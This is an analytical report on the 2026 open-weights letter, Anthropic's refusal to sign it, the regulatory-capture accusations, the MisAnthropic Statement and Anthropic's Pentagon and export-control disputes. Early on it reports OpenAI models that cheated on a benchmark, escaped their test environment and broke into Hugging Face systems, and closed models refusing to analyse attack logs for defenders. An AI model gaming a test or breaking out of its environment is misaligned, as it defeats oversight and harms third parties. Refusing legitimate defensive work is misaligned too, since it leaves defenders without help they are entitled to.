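Safety is much more contentious. The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot take back released weights and modified versions are difficult to trace. But they opposed banning open weights. They wrote that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that a broad community of researchers can find flaws in open models and develop safeguards.

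An incident that month gave some support to the argument about defenders. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A closed lab could solve that problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of its model. Anthropic does roughly this through Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its cyber models without receiving the weights. But vetting takes time, and a small company under attack may not be on any lab's list of approved users.

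The comparison with open-source software is weaker for deliberate misuse than for accidental flaws. If researchers find a bug in open-source software, users generally want the fix and install it. But if they find that an open-weight model helps people build weapons, the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies that malicious users already have. Those users can also remove safeguards fairly easily.

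The passage on distillation distinguishes a "widely used technique" from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, and recommends targeted legal and commercial measures against the latter. It doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. A reader could agree with all of it and still not know whether Moonshot had done anything wrong, even if the White House's accusation was accurate. This vagueness made the passage easier to sign, and perhaps explains how OpenAI could accept it.

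The signers asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, a phrase open to wide interpretation, and favoured "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen body to test models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted that the body's voluntary reviews could eventually become binding. Hassabis still endorsed the letter, so a belief in testing before release, which Amodei shares, was evidently not enough to keep a lab from signing.

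### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website late on 27 July. He began by writing that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He endorsed the letter's call for targeted legal and commercial measures on distillation.

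He objected to the claims that publishing weights "necessarily" makes safeguards easier to build and that putting powerful models in many hands "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite at least as likely in each case. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

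The word "necessarily" is Amodei's, not the letter's, and it somewhat overstates the signers' position. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, which is more cautious than the claim he rejected. But they also stated flatly that open models "broaden defensive capability" and never weighed the help that the same models give attackers, a real gap that Amodei identified.

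The two sides were partly discussing different dangers. The letter's security argument is about cyberattacks, where a defender can use a model to find and fix a weakness before an attacker exploits it. It does not mention biology, where there may be no quick fix. Open models could plausibly help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity and do the reverse in biology, in which case a single verdict on openness would be wrong for one of them.

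Amodei's own proposals followed from two fears. The greater was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether such a model had open weights was irrelevant, he argued, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. Open weights do potentially make this worse, but a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three measures instead:

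1. refusing to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and cracking down on smuggling;
2. deterring industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their supply of chips would ordinarily allow;
3. requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The first two are aimed mainly at the rivalry between states, and the third at misuse and misalignment. Amodei and the letter also differ most on mandatory testing. If protections must wait for "demonstrated" harms, a developer may release a model until there is evidence of damage, whereas Amodei's rule requires evidence before release. Since nobody can recall published weights, testing first makes more sense for the most dangerous capabilities, provided that the tests can detect them.

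An American testing requirement cannot stop a Chinese company from posting weights online, and Amodei acknowledged that effective testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. Mandatory testing could also act as a ban on some open models, because they would have to remain safe after strangers modified them, while the developer of a closed model that failed might add monitoring and try again. Amodei said that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk, and he pointed to research on making them safer. But if researchers found no adequate method, his policy would formally treat everyone alike and still keep the most capable open models off the market.

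His measures would have been awkward for some signers, too. Nvidia, for example, would lose sales under tighter export controls, and the letter doesn't mention chip exports.

### The charge of self-interest

Criticism of Anthropic began before the letter. On 19 July David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Axios described as an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He urged the rest of Silicon Valley to state its position. After OpenAI and Google signed, he criticized only Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quoted his claim that "They won't stop until they kneecap open source" and his advice to watch the company "like a hawk".

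Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, thought Anthropic had held back because open models threatened its business strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese startup 01.AI, wrote that who had not signed was "far more interesting" than who had. Lee was drawing the kind of inference from a missing name that Grossman's closed box of apples illustrates, and he did so before Amodei had given his reasons.

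The commercial case against Anthropic is substantial. It charges premium prices for closed models, which cheap open models threatened, and like OpenAI, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the White House was right about Kimi K3, Moonshot had also directly harmed Anthropic's business, which gave Anthropic another reason to want restrictions. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American labs from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

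Reports of lobbying make Amodei's denial harder to assess. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies had come to officials every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models, but the source did not name Anthropic. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. That is compatible with Amodei's statement, since he openly supports chip controls and action against distillation, which are both restrictions on Chinese rivals. Only evidence that Anthropic had asked for a ban on open weights would contradict him, and none has become public.

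Self-interest also doesn't explain why Anthropic acted differently from its closest competitors, since OpenAI and Google sell closed models and would have gained from a ban too, yet they signed. If a financial stake discredited an argument, it would discredit the letter as well as the reply. Gurley and Sacks invest in technology companies, and Lee's startup makes open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with security tacked on.

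The Next Web also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, the company objected that the capability behind the order was widely available from competitors. Such a restriction takes a tool away from people who follow the rules and leaves the capability with everyone else. Supporters of the July letter could use the same reasoning against a ban on Chinese models.

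The Next Web also gave a good answer to this charge. Anthropic had asked to keep selling a model that it controlled and could withdraw, which is very different from publishing one that anyone can copy forever. Amodei's post, which did not mention the June order, weakens the charge further because he argued that a ban would mostly bind legitimate businesses, applying the June reasoning to his Chinese competitors as well.

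### What the companies did next

Anthropic is not on the final list of signatories, and Microsoft has since stopped adding names. The company did not change its stated position either. By the end of November, the only marked edit to Amodei's post was one from 28 July crediting a research partner, AE Studio. The criticism led Anthropic to explain its position publicly, but there is little sign that it gave up anything of substance, since Forlini described the company's opposition to a ban as long-standing. Amodei was willing to join other joint statements, and on 28 July he joined employees of several labs in the *Pacing the Frontier* petition.

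Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on the day of his reply, giving Anthropic a second chance to join an industry position. The alliance calls for open research and for regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The Next Web counted 37 members at launch, and Axios named SpaceXAI and the startup Thinking Machines among them. Anthropic was not a member, and there is no public sign that it has joined since. The Decoder put the alliance's later membership at more than 230, but that figure may be a mix-up with the letter's similar count of 235.

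Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly explained why it signed late. In explaining Google's support, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company had "long benefited from open source", and Hassabis pointed to DeepMind's record of open science. Both reasons already applied on the Friday, so they do not explain the delay. Given Google's reported part in the campaign, slow internal approval is at least as likely as a change of mind.

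OpenAI said even less. It later told The New York Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress called for a national framework. OpenAI signed after one of its own executives had warned about Chinese open models and after 25 other organisations had signed, which fits the threshold model described earlier. Its decision is equally consistent with Brockman's remarks of 23 July, when he was already speaking against restrictions, before there was a list of signatories.

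The signers got most of what they wanted, even though Anthropic refused to join them. The White House's AI framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and The New York Times reported that the administration had backed off restrictions on Chinese models for now after the outcry from Silicon Valley. How much the letter contributed is unclear. The startups had made their own plea, executives were lobbying privately, and the administration was already defending open-weight development the week of the letter, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

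## What holding out does to a lab's reputation

Refusing to sign a letter harms a company's reputation only if people notice and decide that the company had a bad reason. Both happened to Anthropic within days in July 2026. Critics attributed its refusal to regulatory capture, which they had been alleging for about a year because Anthropic supported chip export controls and state AI laws that other companies opposed.

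### From a refusal to a suspected motive

People easily notice when a lab hasn't signed a public letter, and they look for a motive. The lab might have declined because it dislikes the wording, its lawyers are slow, or it stands to lose money. Outsiders can usually see only its business model, so they tend to think of the financial explanation first, whether or not it is right.

Repetition can make a claim about a lab's motive for holding out seem better supported than it is. Suppose an observer gives a damaging story about a lab a 10% chance of being true, and each report of it is twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false. One report raises the estimate to 18%, and five independent reports would raise it to 78%. But if all five reports came from the same source, the estimate should stay at 18%. The observer often can't tell whether the reports are independent.

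Once people suspect a lab of trying to frighten officials into burdening its rivals, they interpret whatever it says next in that light. Another warning about AI tells them nothing new, because a lab would give it whether or not it was sincere. A denial doesn't help much for the same reason. The suspicion can last for years unless the lab does something that a self-interested company would probably avoid.

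### The regulatory-capture charge

Nvidia accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in August 2025, when Anthropic was calling for strong export controls on chips and Nvidia stood to lose sales. An Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe.

The charge carried more weight when David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made it on 14 October 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas,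 according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarized the claim as saying that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic, and thought this a convenient argument for people who want AI to advance quickly.

Anthropic's full answer came a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei made three arguments against the charge:

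- SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
- Tens of thousands of startups work with Anthropic, so harming them would make no sense.
- Anthropic refused to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, which cost it significant revenue.

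The accusation resurfaced in August 2026, a few weeks after the open-weights letter. The investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and said that "multiple people I trust" had told him of a remark by Amodei. In Baker's version, Amodei had said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the capture charge, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

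Baker didn't claim to have heard the remark himself, and Anthropic denied it. Its communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but added that many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging. He had stopped defending the quotation but kept the conclusion he had drawn from it. If those people had all heard the same rumour, the fact that many believed it was not additional evidence.

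Amodei replied on X on 15 August but, as Sacks pointed out, did not directly address the alleged quotation. He argued that regulation can constrain corporate power as well as entrench it, depending on what the rules require. He compared fair institutions to courts, which may feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. Sacks answered that any AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. He said models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such limits.

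### Evidence on Anthropic's motives

A lab practising regulatory capture would be expected to favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself, while a sincere lab would be expected to sometimes support rules, or adopt practices, that hurt it commercially. These predictions overlap, because a useful safety rule may also happen to help the company proposing it.

The exemption for smaller companies weakens the charge, though less than Amodei suggested. If a rule cost every covered company a hypothetical $20 million a year, a firm just above the $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 4% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, since its annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cited. The exemption protects startups, the companies Sacks said he was worried about, but a mid-sized challenger could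 still struggle.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic wanted rules requiring more rigorous tests for frontier models than for those behind them, which would slow the leaders without constraining companies that were catching up. If lawmakers adopted such rules as described, the rules would help challengers, which is close to the opposite of regulatory capture.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic has tried to make regulation lighter. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticised the company for refusing to back an earlier California bill, SB 1047, until legislators removed key provisions. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 would have overridden many state laws. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the draft also seemed to make it very hard for the executive branch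 to block a dangerous system. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.

These episodes damage Anthropic's claim to be disinterested, but they don't fit well with Sacks's account. A company trying to burden its competitors with rules would not usually lobby to soften them. The episodes fit better with a company's ordinary wish for rules it can accept.

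Amodei answered Calvin with a list of commercially costly decisions. It included strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delay in releasing the Mythos model, the dispute with the Department of War over how the military could use Claude, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each item.

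Some of these actions are better evidence of sincerity than others. Refusing Chinese customers is weaker evidence because, although it loses revenue, it may win political favor in Washington. Biological safeguards can frustrate paying customers and do nothing to hamper competitors, and a company trying to capture a government would have little reason to quarrel with its military. The record makes it unlikely that Anthropic's concern about safety is merely a commercial tactic, though self-interest could still affect how the company drafts particular rules.

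A rule can be good even if the company proposing it has selfish reasons. Kahn argued that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

### How often Anthropic mentions risk

In an analysis published by June 2026, the Financial Times tested part of the fear-mongering charge by counting words in that year's public communications from Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives, including official statements, social media posts and contributed articles. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, safety or regulation, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's, according to Digital Today, which relied on Ars Technica's account of the analysis. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times to OpenAI's 30, "safeguard" 121 times to 33, and "vulnerability"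 128 times to 10.

An eightfold difference is too large to dismiss, and it supports the view that Anthropic talks about danger far more than its closest rival does. But the count doesn't distinguish a warning that AI poses a grave risk from a boast that a new product reduces one. "Vulnerability" is also the normal term for a software flaw, and Anthropic had just introduced Mythos, a model that finds such flaws, so some of the 128 uses probably described what the product did. The comparison also covers only two companies, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was unusually gloomy or OpenAI unusually cheerful.

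Amodei denies that his messaging has been disproportionately negative. Ma reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026) that Amodei said in his August post that his essays gave equal space to benefits, while social media clips picked out the gloomy parts. Counting his words about risk can test that defence only if his words about benefits, such as cures and economic growth, are counted too.

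The figures aren't evidence of motive either, because a company would write about risk often whether it was frightened or manipulative. After June's export-control order against two Anthropic models, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". If Anthropic meant its warnings to win favourable regulation, they backfired badly, but that doesn't prove the warnings were sincere.

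### The MisAnthropic Statement

Sacks and Baker think Anthropic talks about danger too much. A safety-focused lab also answers to people who think it does too little about the danger, including researchers, campaigners and many of its own staff. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI), even as the company warns that such systems could concentrate power and escape human control. It says Anthropic uses its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public, though it has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt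 to gain power in the name of the greater good.

The coalition includes people from different fields and with opposing views on AI. It includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. Leaders of the PauseAI campaign, who want AI development to stop, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants it to speed up. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anyone can apply to sign, so the variety of well-known names is more informative than the total.

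Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that, alongside the statement, the Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The first charge draws on Anthropic's own words. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In its share prospectus, which the Future of Life Institute quoted, Anthropic disclosed that it might "imminently" reach the point that its safety policy defines as AI dramatically accelerating progress. The word "quietly" in the second charge seems unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy, but no one disputes that the pause commitments are gone.

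In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, saying it had sought a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety and remained true to that vision. Amodei had answered similar criticism from Calvin in more detail a month before the statement. He wrote that a company following this strategy has far more influence at the frontier, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and admitted that Anthropic had made some mistakes.

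His argument explains why people who fear AI might still build it quickly. But it could also excuse almost any acceleration, since a lab can always say it would lose influence by falling behind. To persuade this audience, Anthropic would have to specify when it would accept second place.

The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. That label attracts safety-minded staff and customers, but it also exposes Anthropic to an accusation of hypocrisy that a less outspoken lab can avoid.

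### Why concessions to one audience can cost standing with the other

The two groups often want opposite things. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called on Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement and push for binding legislation requiring competitors to do the same. Sacks would presumably call that campaign regulatory capture. Nate Soares (So8res), another signer, argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must do everything possible to change the dangerous circumstances of the race. That would probably mean louder warnings and more lobbying.

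Concessions in the other direction are just as awkward. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei mentioned a $200 million defence agreement, praised President Trump's AI plan and cited studies to show that Claude was not unusually biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the statement as a response to pressure from the administration. A year later, the leaked bill offered companies a more uniform national standard, which most of the industry had wanted, and safety advocates attacked Anthropic for undermining the states.

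A concession may fail to win over the people it is meant for. Critics who already believe a lab is scheming can read a softer position as a tactic, while supporters read it as a retreat. The lab then loses standing with its supporters and gains little elsewhere. Anthropic sees officials' hostility as a business risk. Its prospectus warned of "political backlash" over its safety stance, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026).

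Some decisions don't involve this trade-off. Verdon and the PauseAI leaders disagree about how fast AI should advance, but both object to Anthropic's growing power. Rules that restrain only the largest labs might address part of that complaint, if Anthropic accepted them even when they delayed its own products.

### Surveys, hiring and departures

Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's "idiosyncrasies" had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners, though this is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This isn't a measurement either, since the researchers Adler knows are not a random sample of the field.

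Baker blames Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, while Amodei blames a distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades. A general poll showing that people dislike AI fits both explanations. A better test would be to ask the same developers, before and after the July letter, how much they trust Anthropic and a company that signed, such as Google. If trust in Anthropic fell more than trust in Google, its refusal to sign would be a plausible cause, although its other disputes that summer would still complicate the comparison.

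Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, so its hiring shows no sign of a general boycott. But a company can keep growing while the people most worried about safety leave or stop applying. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Landymore (2026) writes that Amodei reportedly worries that some new hires do not share the mission, though the article's headline, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, is much harsher than that concern. Rapid growth and the prospect of valuable shares could bring in such hires even if the company's reputation were undamaged.

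The clearest example of a departure is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One prominent resignation can't establish a trend, but a lack of public complaints from other former staff would not be very reassuring either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an allegation that Anthropic once put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI was criticized for a similar practice. Comparing safety researchers' departure rates with those of other staff and other labs would provide far better evidence than headcount or individual resignations.

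## What holding out costs in contracts, regulation and investment

A damaged reputation costs a lab money only when someone with money or authority acts on it. In Anthropic's case, that was mostly the US government, which tried to cut the company off from federal business in February 2026 and forced two of its models offline in June. Customers largely kept buying from the company, and investors largely kept funding it.

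### The political risks in Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus listing its risks. In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its public positions, stated values and policy advocacy had attracted "criticism from influential political figures" and might attract more, according to Stanciuc. It said the consequences could include investigations, selective use of rules against it, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff.

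Anthropic did not name President Trump in its IPO filing, although Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quoted Axios' view that "the subtext is clear". Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue.

These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic has lost anything. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, and a specific warning helps the company defend itself. Adding a remote risk takes only a few lines, so lawyers include nearly everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. SpaceX also warned investors that worse relations with US agencies could harm its business, according to Deccan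 Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long, at 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 15,600 words for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, another technology company. But the length mainly reflects how many risks the lawyers could think of, including the chance that AI endangers humanity, and is weak evidence of how likely any of them is.

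Anthropic's statements about past events are more informative, because a company can also be liable for misstating facts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists the two main events: the government's ban and supply-chain designation early in the year, and the export restrictions in June. Yet Anthropic wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the ban and designation.

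### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest test so far of what a lab risks by holding out. Much of what is known about it comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

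US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

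In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. It also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection.

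Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to have autonomous weapons operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could limit it by contract.

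On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

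### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said the agreement also reflected two principles: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. As written, these are close to the limits Anthropic had refused to give up.

The difference was in how the limits worked. OpenAI relied on existing law and Pentagon policy, along with a technical "safety layer". Anthropic wanted its own contractual prohibitions, which would apply even if the law proved too permissive. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater".

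That was a rival's judgement, made in anger. A technical safeguard can have an advantage over a contract, because it can limit use without relying on the customer's honesty. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically enforce its terms, so it was relying on that honesty too. But Anthropic was most worried about surveillance that is lawful only because Congress has not yet updated the law, and a safeguard that allows everything lawful doesn't prevent that.

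### The ban and the supply-chain designation

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military and have large deals with Anthropic.

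The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. One defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress wrote that law with attacks on military networks in mind, and the Pentagon's early instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Officials feared that the company might disable Claude during an operation, or secretly train its moral views into a model before delivering it. The first fear doesn't fit the evidence. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government later backed away from claiming otherwise. The second fear is harder to dismiss, since tests may miss behaviour that a developer has hidden. But it applies to every lab that sells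 a model nobody fully understands, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain law. She was particularly critical of the government's own conduct, which was unusual for a government dealing with a suspected saboteur. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

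The federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the designation under the second law, had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. Three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while they considered the case (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

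On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the law or the Constitution, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the company was still waiting for an outcome by mid-November.

The split rulings in August and September presumably have much the same effect on Anthropic as similarly divided rulings in the spring. Those shut it out of Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

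The courts also disagreed about whether officials acted against Anthropic because of its public criticism. Lin concluded that they had punished the company for criticising them publicly and would probably have made a deal with it quietly afterwards. The government argued that it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. If Lin was right, a lab that objected privately might have lost little more than a contract.

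Defenders of the Pentagon thought that Lin had missed the practical problem. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential technology. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude to write advertisements.

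### Support from the rest of the industry

In April, four trade associations representing the industry in which Anthropic competes supported its case in Washington: TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) sets out their joint argument. Dozens of employees of AI companies also backed Anthropic in the California case.

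The associations were mainly defending their own members, and did not argue that Anthropic was right about surveillance or autonomous weapons. Many members had included Claude in products they sold to the government, or had used it to build them, and had spent weeks working out from social media posts whether they had to redesign those products. The associations also feared that if officials could turn a disagreement over contract terms into a national security finding, they could do the same to any supplier.

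The associations' support did not win back the Pentagon's business, but it shows that companies may defend a holdout's right to refuse without sharing its position, at least when the punishment threatens them too. Nobody had that reason to defend Anthropic over the open-weights letter, because criticism of one company for not signing did not endanger the signers.

### How much the Pentagon dispute cost

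The lost government revenue was small. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. All its government contracts together brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle.

Anthropic feared losing much more revenue from private companies. It told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

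The estimate of billions deserves some scepticism. Anthropic gave it while asking a judge to stop the restrictions, when it had every reason to stress the harm. The estimate was also for restrictions in full effect, which never happened because Lin blocked them within a month. The customer inquiries and the switch to a rival did happen, but the inquiries may not have led to cancellations, and Anthropic has not published the total it lost.

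Some costs may take longer to appear. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protection. It also warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. A bank choosing an AI supplier for the next five years might reasonably prefer one that isn't in a dispute with the government, even if the bank thinks Anthropic is in the right.

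### The export-control order of June 2026

The government's second intervention came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for all users, including Americans, probably because an online service often can't tell which of its users are foreign. It restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

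Governments use export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and the Commerce Department said it was concerned about what the models could do. If competitors offered the same capability, as Anthropic argued in objecting to the order, the order mainly disadvantaged one company.

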